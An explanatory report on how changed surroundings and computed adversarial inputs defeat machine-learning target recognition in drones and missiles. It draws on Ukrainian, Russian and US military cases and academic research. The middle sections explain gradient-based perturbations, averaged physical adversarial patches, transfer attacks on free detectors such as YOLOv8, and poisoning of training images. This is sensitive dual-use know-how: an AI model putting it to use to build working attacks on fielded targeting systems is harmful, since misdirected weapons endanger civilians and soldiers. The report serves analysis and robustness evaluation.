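# How changed surroundings and generated inputs defeat machine-learning weapons

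## How a learned target classifier works and how an opponent can make it fail

A machine-learning weapon finds, identifies or follows its target using a program that has learned from examples. The program is usually a classifier, which takes an input such as a photograph and assigns it a label such as "truck". Engineers supply labelled pictures instead of writing rules for what a truck looks like, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its labels mostly match the engineers' labels. The same approach works for thermal images, radar and radio signals, though ordinary drone video is the easiest example to understand.

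Such weapons are already common. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counted more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision that Ukrainian units use to strike targets, in *Smart weapons* (2026). In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay for NATO's air power centre, Alhajjar (2022) points out that armies most want these machines in enemy-held areas, because those are the most dangerous for soldiers, but that the enemy also has the most control over the surroundings there. The enemy can use paint, nets or decoys to change the scene until it no longer looks like the pictures the classifier learned from. An enemy with some technical skill can also compute a pattern that exploits how the classifier processes an image.

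### From the camera to the strike

When an attack drone films a truck parked beside a tree line, its onboard computer receives each frame as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A program called a detector turns the grid into a list of rectangles marking where objects are, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Much of the software on Ukrainian drones builds on free detectors such as YOLOv8 ("You Only Look Once"), according to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. It describes a commercial kit, ZIR, whose computer and camera fit in a module about the size of a bar of soap.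 According to the study, ZIR locks onto targets from 1 km away, and its labels include infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks.

A false negative at this stage means that no rectangle appears on the truck. A pilot watching the video may still spot the truck, but if nobody is watching, no later stage can act on it and the drone flies on. Misses are frequent even in a well-resourced system. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that its Avengers Labs platform, built around 5 million labelled battlefield frames, detects 70% of the enemy equipment that appears in its video streams and takes 2.2 seconds for each item. The ministry gives no false-positive rate, which makes the 70% hard to judge, because any detector can find more targets if its users accept more false reports.

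They make that choice by setting a threshold. Software discards every rectangle that scores below it, say below 0.6. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a camera passes over 1,000 objects, ten of them real targets, and the detector finds seven of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The operator then receives seven correct reports and about ten false ones. A higher threshold removes some of the false reports but probably also one or two of the correct ones. If a person checks each report, a low threshold is tolerable because false positives mainly take up time and attention. Without a person, the threshold has to be high, which makes hiding easier because the opponent only needs to lower the score a little to get below it.

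A tracker then links the rectangle in one frame to the rectangle in the next, so that the truck keeps a single identity while it and the drone both move. During terminal guidance, the steering on the final approach, the tracker keeps the drone pointed at its target. Some trackers don't need a label. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, describes machine vision that lets a drone store an image of a target and lock onto the target even while it moves. This is much simpler than recognising a truck, and it fails in different ways. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes vision modules for small drones, told the Kyiv Independent that a lock on a set of pixels can fail when the target passes through shadow or behind trees, and that his newer software recognises the target through such changes. If the drone loses its lock in the last seconds, when jamming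 may already have cut the pilot's link, the drone is wasted. It is worse if the lock slips onto a neighbouring object, because the drone then hits something nobody chose as a target.

In most published accounts a human approves the target before the final approach. The blog benborges.xyz, in *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025), relays a report in the German newspaper Bild about strike videos from a Ukrainian unit, in which green boxes mark possible targets on the operator's screen. The operator can lose the chance to hit a real target by wrongly rejecting it, or turn a software error into an attack by accepting a false one. How often a person would catch such an error depends on the picture quality and the time available, both of which are limited on a cheap drone. Pilots told CSIS of signal delays of two to three seconds. Kate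 Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that models trained on footage from cheap analogue cameras can tell a tank from a human but not a soldier from a civilian. The operator has to make that hardest distinction from the same poor video. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional scenario with technical notes, gives its analyst three minutes to review a file and warns of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without examining it. Because the scenario is fictional, it is not evidence of how common the habit is, but the mechanism is plausible.

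With automatic engagement, no person decides whether to strike. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, the model would report a high-probability match, which would be enough to "trip the engagement threshold", and the drone would dive. A false negative would leave the drone circling until its battery was empty, and a false positive would send it into a decoy, a civilian car or a friendly vehicle. Alhajjar lists strikes on friendly vehicles among the dangers, along with the opposite error, in which the software labels an enemy jet a bird. How much of this already happens is disputed. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a reported test in which Ukrainian drones selected and struck targets with no human oversight. The claim comes from a drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Kyiv has not confirmed it and officially fields no such systems.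 Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose and bombed a target by itself, with the help of a map that a human had drawn.

### Changing the scene

A classifier's training examples are a sample from a range of inputs called its training distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between that range and what the camera sees in use, and engineers call an input far from the training data "out of distribution". Training penalises only errors on the examples, so the classifier learns whatever features separated trucks from non-trucks in those pictures. These might be an outline or a wheel, or the kind of road on which trucks were usually photographed. The classifier still produces a label and a score for a picture unlike any of the examples, and the score can be high. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*,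 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a false front, because they work on natural inputs but fail on inputs that are improbable under the data distribution.

Weather alone can cause distribution shift. In a Ukrainian field test that the Kyiv Independent attended, light rain blurred the camera of a small attack drone and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered and found its practice target, a car. An opponent can deliberately cause the same kind of failure by draping nets over a vehicle, breaking up its outline or painting it with a pattern absent from the training images, as with the striped trucks in the war in Ukraine. The classifier then usually misses the vehicle, which is a false negative. Decoys cause false positives instead. An inflatable tank works as a decoy because it falls within the training distribution for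 "tank". It has the outline and proportions that the weights respond to, and the only properties it lacks, such as steel and an engine, are ones that an ordinary camera cannot record.

The opponent can do all of this without knowing anything about the model, including whether the drone carries one, and much of the material is ordinary military camouflage. But the opponent also cannot predict the effect. A new paint scheme may lower the detector's score, leave it unchanged, or make the vehicle easier to find, and the opponent can learn which only from experience.

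The little evidence about real adversaries suggests that they start with crude methods. The 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the standard American taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an investigation of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the investigators found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing the alterations. The parallel with weapons is loose, because fraudsters can test a web page far more easily than a soldier can test a paint scheme, but the finding is still a reason to take simple tricks seriously.

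The CSIS study is inconsistent about whether current drones can cope with such tricks. Its summary says AI software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but its chapter on target recognition calls them one of the most pressing challenges and says they confuse both algorithms and operators. Both can be true if the software handles the decoys it has trained on and fails on new ones. That would fit the study's remark that Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models as the enemy's methods change. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft by sound, gives a rough idea of the pace: its team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone. If collecting images takes about as long, a change of scene would protect the opponent for about a week, plus the time the other side needs to notice the change and update its drones.

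### Computing an input against the model

An adversarial example is an input computed to make a model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label of their choice. For every network they studied and each image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. Changes computed for handwritten digits reduced accuracy on those digits to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made digits nearly unreadable to people, but about half still got the right label.

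Their search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it the following year with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, and L is the loss, a number that is larger when the model's answer is worse and that training reduces. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The attacker uses only the sign of each entry, and changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, brightening it if the sign is plus and darkening it if the sign is minus, so that each change raises the loss.

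A classifier simple enough to check by hand makes the effect clear. Let its score be a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, with a positive score meaning "truck" and a negative one "no truck". The image has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pixels with values from 0 to 1, the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01, and a picture of a truck scores +1.5. The attacker chooses ε = 0.02, which is about five of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary digital image. For a truck the loss rises as the score falls, so the method darkens each pixel that has a positive weight and brightens each pixel that has a negative one. A single pixel lowers the score by 0.0002 on average, which is nothing. All of them together lower it by

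0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2

and the score drops from +1.5 to −0.5. With the usual conversion of scores into confidence, the classifier goes from 82% sure of a truck to 38%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.01, they would typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundred times less. This is why a classifier can be robust to a noisy camera and defenceless against a computed change, and why more pixels can make matters worse: the limit on each pixel stays the same while the sum grows.

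Real detectors are deep networks, whose score is not a simple weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same reasoning still applies because such networks behave almost linearly around any given image. When they altered handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, a large change that left the digits readable, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. The attack worked, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight path from an original image to its adversarial version crosses many of the network's separate linear pieces, which contradicts their explanation's assumption of a single linear region. The worked example is therefore exact for a weighted sum and only a rough guide for a deep network.

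The same step can produce either kind of error. An attacker can raise the loss for the true label so that the model misses the truck, or lower the loss for a chosen label so that the model reports a truck, or a school bus, where there is none.

### Why a physical pattern needs an average

An army can change the objects in front of an enemy drone's camera, but not the pixels inside it. A change of 0.02 per pixel is lost when it is printed and then filmed, because the printer gets the colours slightly wrong, the sun moves, the camera adds noise, and each dot falls on a different pixel once the drone has flown a few metres. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) noted that standard adversarial examples fail for these reasons, and that this might have suggested real systems were safe.

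Their answer was to put the disturbances into the computation. The attacker looks for one pattern that works on average over all the views that are likely to occur. For a patch p that goes onto or beside an object, the objective is

p* = argmaxₚ E[ L( f( A(p, x, l, t) ), y ) ]

A(p, x, l, t) is the picture of scene x with the patch p placed at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size or light. The model is f, the loss L measures how wrong its answer is for the true label y, and E is the average over randomly drawn scenes, locations and transformations. The computer repeatedly draws a batch of these combinations, works out how each pixel of the patch should change to raise the average loss, and adjusts the patch. Features that help in one view and hurt in the next cancel out, leaving a pattern that misleads the model from most directions.

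In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues used a variant of this objective that maximises the probability of a chosen false label. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker next to the banana, the classifier reported a toaster with 99% confidence. In their digital tests, the computed patch was far more effective than a picture of a real toaster, so unlike a decoy, it relies on something stronger than resemblance. Athalye and colleagues applied the averaging to solid objects. They printed a toy turtle with a computed texture and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier called it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in only two. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was classified that way in 59 of 100 photographs.

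Athalye and colleagues observed that a pattern has to make a larger change to work under a wider range of conditions. A pattern for a vehicle that drones may approach from any side, at any height and in any weather will therefore tend to be big and conspicuous. This matters much more if an operator has to approve the target than if no person is looking.

There are also reasons for caution in applying these results to weapons. Both teams attacked classifiers that assign one label to a whole picture, so a very salient sticker can determine that label. A detector reports many objects at once. Brown and colleagues expected that a detector would label their patch a toaster and leave the rest of the picture alone, so it would still report a truck next to the patch. To hide the truck, the pattern must push every overlapping rectangle below the threshold, which is why Vassilev and colleagues describe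 detectors as the harder target. A drone's camera also takes many frames during an approach. Even if the pattern succeeds in 82% of photographs, a few failures may be enough for a detection, depending on how many consistent frames the software requires. Later researchers have computed patterns against detectors directly, some of them with generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of networks trained against each other.

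### What the attacker has to know

To compute the gradient in these formulas, an attacker needs the target model or a substitute. In a white-box attack, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between, for example when the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find an adversarial example. An attacker can easily send that many to an online service. It is hard to imagine doing so with a drone in flight, but it might be possible with a captured drone if its software still runs.

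An army could more realistically rely on transfer, in which an attack computed on one model also works on a different one. Szegedy and colleagues discovered transfer along with adversarial examples. They altered digits against each of six models until that model got every one wrong, then fed them to the other five. The error rates ran from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Transfer is therefore unreliable, and an attacker who cannot test the result cannot know how well the attack will work. Computing the pattern against several models at once should improve the odds. Brown and colleagues did so with four models and found that the patch also fooled a fifth, which they had not used to compute it. When they tried a printed patch on a commercial phone app, it had some effect only if it filled a significant part of the picture.

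Ukrainian firms encrypt their drones' onboard software to keep Russia from reverse engineering it, according to CSIS, and this hinders a white-box attack even after a drone is captured. But if much of that software is based on YOLOv8, an enemy can download the same free detector and compute a pattern that fools it. The pattern might also fool the drone's version if that version is still similar enough to the original. No public source shows that either side has done this.

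In a poisoning attack, the opponent inserts or alters training examples so that the trained model makes errors generally, or only when a chosen trigger appears in the image. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers take some of their training images from social media. An enemy could conceivably plant altered images there.

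## Military trials in which a changed scene defeated target recognition

U.S. military target-recognition systems have failed several times without anyone computing a pattern to fool them. Marines got past a person detector by doing somersaults and by hiding under a cardboard box. An Air Force program failed when its own testers switched to a different view of the target. Snow reportedly halved the accuracy of Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program. These accounts come from officials and journalists, and the test reports are not public, so the figures are rough and many details are missing.

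### Marines against a person detector

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wanted a sensor that would warn an infantry squad of people approaching through a city. Phil Root, deputy director of one of its offices, described a trial of the robotic system to the analyst Paul Scharre, who recounted it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to supply training data. On the seventh day they played a game in which any Marine who touched the robot undetected would win.

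In one trial, eight Marines approached a robot in the middle of a traffic circle and it detected none of them, according to a book quoted by Business Insider. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two giggled as they approached under a cardboard box, and another walked up behind the branches of a fir tree.

Scharre attributes the detector's failure to distribution shift, because the training data showed people walking and nobody in the game walked normally in plain view. But the tricks probably worked for different reasons. A somersaulting Marine is fully visible, so training on pictures of people rolling and crawling would probably have fixed that failure. A Marine under a box is hidden, and a detector that reported "box" would have been correct. A human guard would stop the Marines because boxes do not cross a traffic circle by themselves. A detector that examines one frame at a time cannot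 make that inference, however many pictures of people its developers add. A simple motion alarm might have caught all eight Marines, but it would also go off for dogs and passing cars.

Neither article gives the date, the type of sensor, the model or, more importantly, the number of Marines walking normally that the system detected under the same conditions. If it had missed many of those as well, the eight misses would be weak evidence that the tricks worked. Eight attempts are also few. A system with a 31% chance of detecting each Marine independently would miss all eight about one time in twenty. Root considered people a harder subject than vehicles, because a tank looks the same when it moves and a person does not. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023. The speed of the Marines' success is harder to dismiss, since they needed only a day to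 find tricks that six days of data collection had not covered.

### A missile seen from above

An experimental Air Force targeting program performed well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It did poorly with data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said in December 2021 that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own confidence was 90%. Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

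The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result cannot show which change caused the failure. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, explained that this kind of failure arises when most training images are taken from the same vantage point. An air force cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side, whereas developers of driverless cars can simply photograph more pedestrians. Some developers use synthetic images to make up for missing photographs.

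Defense One's account doesn't give the number of images, the model or the program's score under the original conditions. It also doesn't define "right", which could mean that the program found one missile in four or that one in four of its reports was correct. A commander would react very differently to missed missiles than to false alarms.

Simpson was more worried by the 90% than by the 25%. A confidence score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the reports with a score of 0.9 are correct. Suppose, with invented values, that hitting a real missile launcher is worth 1 and hitting something else costs 4. If p is the probability that a report is correct, a strike is worth making on average only when

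p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4

which means p must exceed 0.8. At the program's stated 0.9, a strike appears to be worth 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5. At the true 0.25 it is worth 0.25 − 3 = −2.75. A program with the same accuracy and an honest score of 0.25 would have stayed below the threshold, and the cost would have been a missed target or the time for a second look.

False confidence can also spoil sensor fusion, in which software combines the outputs of several sensors to decide what is present. The software treats a score of 0.9 as odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a missile, when the true odds were 3 to 1 against. This overstates the evidence by a factor of 27, enough to outweigh a radar that correctly found nothing.

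### Maven in snow and jungle

Project Maven began in 2017 as software for finding objects in drone video and grew into a targeting platform that all the US armed services use. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026), in 2024 Maven's algorithms could reportedly identify a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. Bloomberg, which published these figures early that year, put soldiers at 84%. Without a figure for soldiers in snow, nobody outside the programme can tell how much of the drop came from the algorithms and how much from snow hiding the tanks from any observer. The number of images and the kind of sensor are also missing.

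The background can affect target recognition as much as the weather. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist, interviewed many of Maven's builders and users for her book *Project Maven*. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the book, models that had a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine the algorithms also had trouble with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. No one had created these conditions to deceive the algorithms, but an opponent who learned of the failures could choose to move in snow or along a forest edge.

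Developers can repair such failures if they can get new pictures. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that Maven's first models for Ukraine did not suit the country, its snow or its tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images, pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms and retrained the models overnight. The training images included the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, which had stalled and was easy to photograph. The repair was incomplete. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, which would come to 1,000 false reports over an area ten kilometres by ten.

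Two published figures for Maven's early performance come from different places and may also measure different things. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that a week into combat trials in the Middle East, the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that more than half of the detections in early use in Somalia were incorrect, and that special operators there at first disconnected the software. A detector that finds 80 of 100 real objects and adds 100 false ones has found 80% of the objects, yet 56% of its detections are wrong. "Accuracy" in a press account could mean either the share of real objects found or the share of detections that are correct.

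According to C4ISRNET, an Army corps tested AI-assisted targeting with commercial satellite images in the first Scarlet Dragon exercise in late 2020. The algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open, and the system passed its location to a Marine missile unit. The inflatable stood in for a real tank, so this was the desired output. In a war, the same detection would be a false positive, and the missile would be used on a decoy.

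### What a high test score covers

Developers usually set aside some of their labelled images before training and test the classifier on them afterwards. If it labels 950 of 1,000 such images correctly, its true accuracy on images of that kind is very likely between 93% and 97%. This shows that the classifier has done more than memorize its training images, but it does not establish how accurate the classifier will be on other kinds of images. A larger test of the same sort would only give a more precise estimate for the original kind.

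If a share q of the inputs in the field is unfamiliar, the overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × a + q × b

where a is the accuracy on familiar inputs and b the accuracy on unfamiliar ones. With a = 95% and b = 30%, a tenth of unfamiliar inputs lowers the result only to 88.5%. For a commercial product, q depends mostly on chance and may stay small. In war the opponent has every reason to push q towards 1, where the 95% no longer counts for anything.

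*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested target recognition on a public collection of images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines many echoes from a moving platform into a detailed picture. Earlier work had reached 95% accuracy on this collection, but with training and test images of exactly the same vehicles, in the same configurations and against the same backgrounds. A model trained on only one variant of the T-72 tank recognised that variant 93.44% of the time and other T-72 variants 71.59% of the time. For the BMP-2, an infantry fighting vehicle, accuracy fell from 80.45% to 67.65%. Another model, trained only on simulated radar images, averaged 77.22% across the T-72s, which is lower than the first model's accuracy on the variant it was trained on but higher than its accuracy on the other variants.

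Official testers have run into the same problem with Knifefish, an underwater drone that hunts mines and whose data a classification algorithm analyses after each mission. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), assessed it in the 2019 fiscal year. DOT&E's *Surface Mine Countermeasures (SMCM) Unmanned Undersea Vehicle (UUV)* calls the tests adequate for their objectives, but they took place in waters similar to those where the developers had trained and tuned the algorithm, so the office could not assess how well Knifefish would perform anywhere new. Frequent updates add to the difficulty, because a model retrained overnight for Ukraine is effectively a new model to a tester. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing AI (2025) names the rapid pace of configuration changes as one reason why evaluators struggle to generalise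 from particular tests.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The best recent measurements come from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested general image models that anyone can download. These models, of the CLIP type, learn from internet pictures and their captions and can assign labels without further training. They had to tell 18 types of military vehicle apart while simulated snow, in the form of small grey dots, covered from 0% to 100% of the image. The researchers' robustness score is the average accuracy over all these levels divided by the accuracy without snow. The last column gives the average accuracy, calculated by multiplying the published score by the published accuracy without snow.

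| Model | Accuracy without snow | Robustness score | Average accuracy over all snow levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPA, 304 million parameters, no extra training | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30% |
| The same, with its final layer trained on the vehicles | 88.0% | 36.0% | 32% |
| PE-Core, 90 million parameters, no extra training | 70.5% | 47.4% | 33% |
| PE-Core, 1.88 billion parameters, no extra training | 88.5% | 71.4% | 63% |

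Training on clean vehicle pictures added 32 points of accuracy in clear conditions but almost nothing on average in simulated snow, which consisted of grey dots. Of the two models that reach 88% without snow, one is about twice as accurate as the other once the dots are added. Newer and larger models are considerably more robust, although the largest is probably too demanding for the computer on a cheap drone. A mid-sized PE-Core model lost 21.6 points when vertical bars hid about 80% of the image, and 60.2 points when simulated rain covered the same area. A fine-meshed net might therefore reduce accuracy more than a tree trunk, though the TNO team tested neither, and grey dots are only a crude imitation of real snow.

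A year later the same organisation tried that mid-sized model on real footage. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, took 289 images of vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine and had the model sort them into broad categories such as trucks and self-propelled artillery. It was right for 81% of the images from one video, 88% from another and only 45% from the third. The video with 81% was the snowy one, and the 45% came from low-quality footage. Three videos are a small sample, and the model may have been trained on them because they were public. Still, the result suggests that a modern model can cope with a snowy road but fail on poor-quality images, which many cheap drones provide. The 2026 study was testing a tool meant to find and describe such weaknesses automatically. The tool grouped the bad images together but described them with words such as "silhouette"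 and "lighting" and did not mention their poor quality.

Evidence about fielded systems is thinner. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that in 2024 Brigadier General John Cogbill, deputy commander of the Army corps that uses Maven most prominently, gave the system a "C". He said that the corps had checked it every 90 days against a 2020 baseline and that it improved every time, but he gave no figures. In the check he described, an analyst confirms or rejects what the software has labelled a tank, which would reveal false positives but not the tanks that the software missed. Results are worse on small drones. Manson told Bateman in March 2026 that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the American drones covered in her book, although algorithms trained on images of Chinese ships sometimes recognised a destroyer.

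Independent figures may be slow to appear. Maven's budget is secret, and Kraus notes that the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, does not list it among Defense-wide and Army programmes. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which summarises an audit for Congress. The number had recovered to 45 by September, but the office oversaw 173 programmes that fiscal year, down from 265 the year before. The auditors warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but did not identify a case of this.

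## Tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks in the war in Ukraine

Russian forces have repeatedly changed how their equipment looks to a camera. They laid tyres on bombers from about August 2023, painted aircraft outlines on airfields, and began painting supply trucks in black and white stripes in late May 2026. Ukrainian forces can study each trick and retrain their software, whereas the Marines with their cardboard box had to fool a detector for only one day. Neither side has published how often software recognises an aircraft or a truck with and without these measures, so arguments about their effectiveness are based on how the drones work and on what soldiers and experts have told journalists.

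### Tyres on the wings

Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, dates the first tyres to around August 2023. A satellite photograph from 28 August shows them on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95MS bomber at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border that Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. Tyres later appeared on other types of aircraft. In October 2024, DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of the Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle.

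The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argued that Russia used the tyres to confuse the seekers of incoming missiles, the cameras and computers that steer them at the end of their flight. The timing fits this explanation. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, which find their targets with an infrared camera in that final phase, and was starting to use a version of its own Neptune missile that reportedly does the same. Some observers instead took the tyres for crude armour.

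In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public discussion of AI that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone treated this as confirmation of its theory, but Moore was talking about vision models in general, named no missile and gave no test result. The remark makes it credible that tyres can spoil recognition, but does not establish that a Ukrainian weapon ever missed because of them.

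### Comparing the scene with a stored picture

An image-matching seeker need not have learned anything from examples. Planners load a library of reference pictures before launch, and the missile's computer compares them with what the camera sees. One simple way to do this is to slide the reference picture across the camera image and calculate a correlation at each position:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² )

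Here aᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the reference picture, bᵢ is the brightness of the matching pixel in the camera image, and ā and b̄ are the averages. Identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

Suppose 40 pixels of the reference picture show the aircraft and have the value 1, and the other 60 show concrete and have the value 0. If tyres make four of the aircraft pixels look like concrete, the score falls only to 0.92. With ten such pixels it is 0.80, and with 20 it is 0.61. A seeker that requires a score of 0.8 would still find the aircraft until the tyres hid about a quarter of it. Twenty tyres, each a metre across, cover about 16 square metres, roughly a tenth of one Tu-95 wing. The number reported at Olenya would hardly lower this score. Real seekers may compare edges instead of brightness, and tyres could disrupt that match more because they add dozens of edges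 that the reference picture lacks. For an infrared camera, the effect also depends on how much warmer or cooler the rubber is than the metal around it.

Image-matching seekers and learned detectors also need different fixes. Tyres work against an image-matching seeker only until planners load a new reference picture, which may take just one recent photograph. Ground crews can then move the tyres. A learned detector copes better with new angles and lighting because it was trained on many pictures, but its developers may need a large number of new ones before it reliably recognises an aircraft with tyres on it.

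### Painted aircraft and other decoys

Russia also painted the outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the ground at Engels-2, near a real bomber with tyres on top. Justin Bronk, an airpower expert at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, a think tank, judged in RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* (2024) that the outlines were probably false targets for attack drones that recognise aircraft shapes with simple cameras.

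Suppose, with rates invented for illustration, that an airfield has ten aircraft and ten painted outlines of aircraft, and a detector flags 90% of the aircraft and 60% of the outlines. It reports nine real targets and six false ones. If the attacker assigns five drones to these reports at random, on average three will hit an aircraft and two will hit concrete. If tyres placed on the aircraft lower their detection rate to 50%, the detector reports five aircraft and six outlines, and on average fewer than half of the drones hit an aircraft. The two measures work better together because the tyres make the aircraft harder to recognise without affecting how often the detector flags the outlines.

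The 60% figure is the doubtful one. An outline has no height and casts no shadow, so a drone approaching at a low angle should distinguish it from a real bomber more easily than one diving from above. Planners can also mark the outlines on a satellite photograph and tell the drones to ignore those positions, but the drones would then ignore a real bomber parked there. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, warned in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would not be enough against advanced algorithms. According to The War Zone's account of the talk, he said a decoy also had to imitate an aircraft's signature and the activity around it.

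Not every changed surface in this war is meant to deceive software. In RUSI's *Russia is painting dark stripes on its warships*, the sea-power researcher Sidharth Kaushal explained how the stripes some Russian warships received in 2023 might deceive the human operator of a sea drone. Russia's decoy drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, are meant to deceive air defences. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) reports that both carry a reflector that makes them resemble an armed Shahed drone on radar. Maurin puts their price below $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more, so the decoys are worth their price even if they only occasionally draw a missile.

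### The strikes of June 2025

Ukraine attacked Russia's bomber bases on 1 June 2025 in Operation Spider's Web, and the tyres did not prevent heavy losses. The Security Service of Ukraine had smuggled small drones into Russia in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. It launched 117 of them from just outside the airfields, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. The service claimed in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* that it hit 41 aircraft. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), which matched videos with satellite images, counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. Four of the destroyed aircraft were Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, where DroneXL had reported tyres the previous October. The Moscow Times (2025) also reported tyres on the wings of attacked aircraft.

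The drones had human pilots, who could still easily recognise a bomber with tyres on its wings, so this was hardly a test of tyres against recognition software. According to CSIS, each drone carried a webcam, a small computer and a modem that connected it to its pilot through Russia's mobile phone networks. The drones ran ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that holds a drone steady and on course when the signal lags. It can also fly to a set position without recognising anything there. Janes thinks operators probably took manual control near the targets.

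Some drones may have finished the attack without a pilot. The Security Service said, in a statement quoted by Janes, that some lost their signal and continued "using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route" until they reached a designated target. The statement does not specify how many drones did this, or whether their software recognised the aircraft or flew to a stored position. CSIS believes that Ukrainian teams probably trained vision models on retired bombers in museums such as the one in Poltava to find weak points like fuel tanks, but it found no public confirmation that any drone chose its own aim point.

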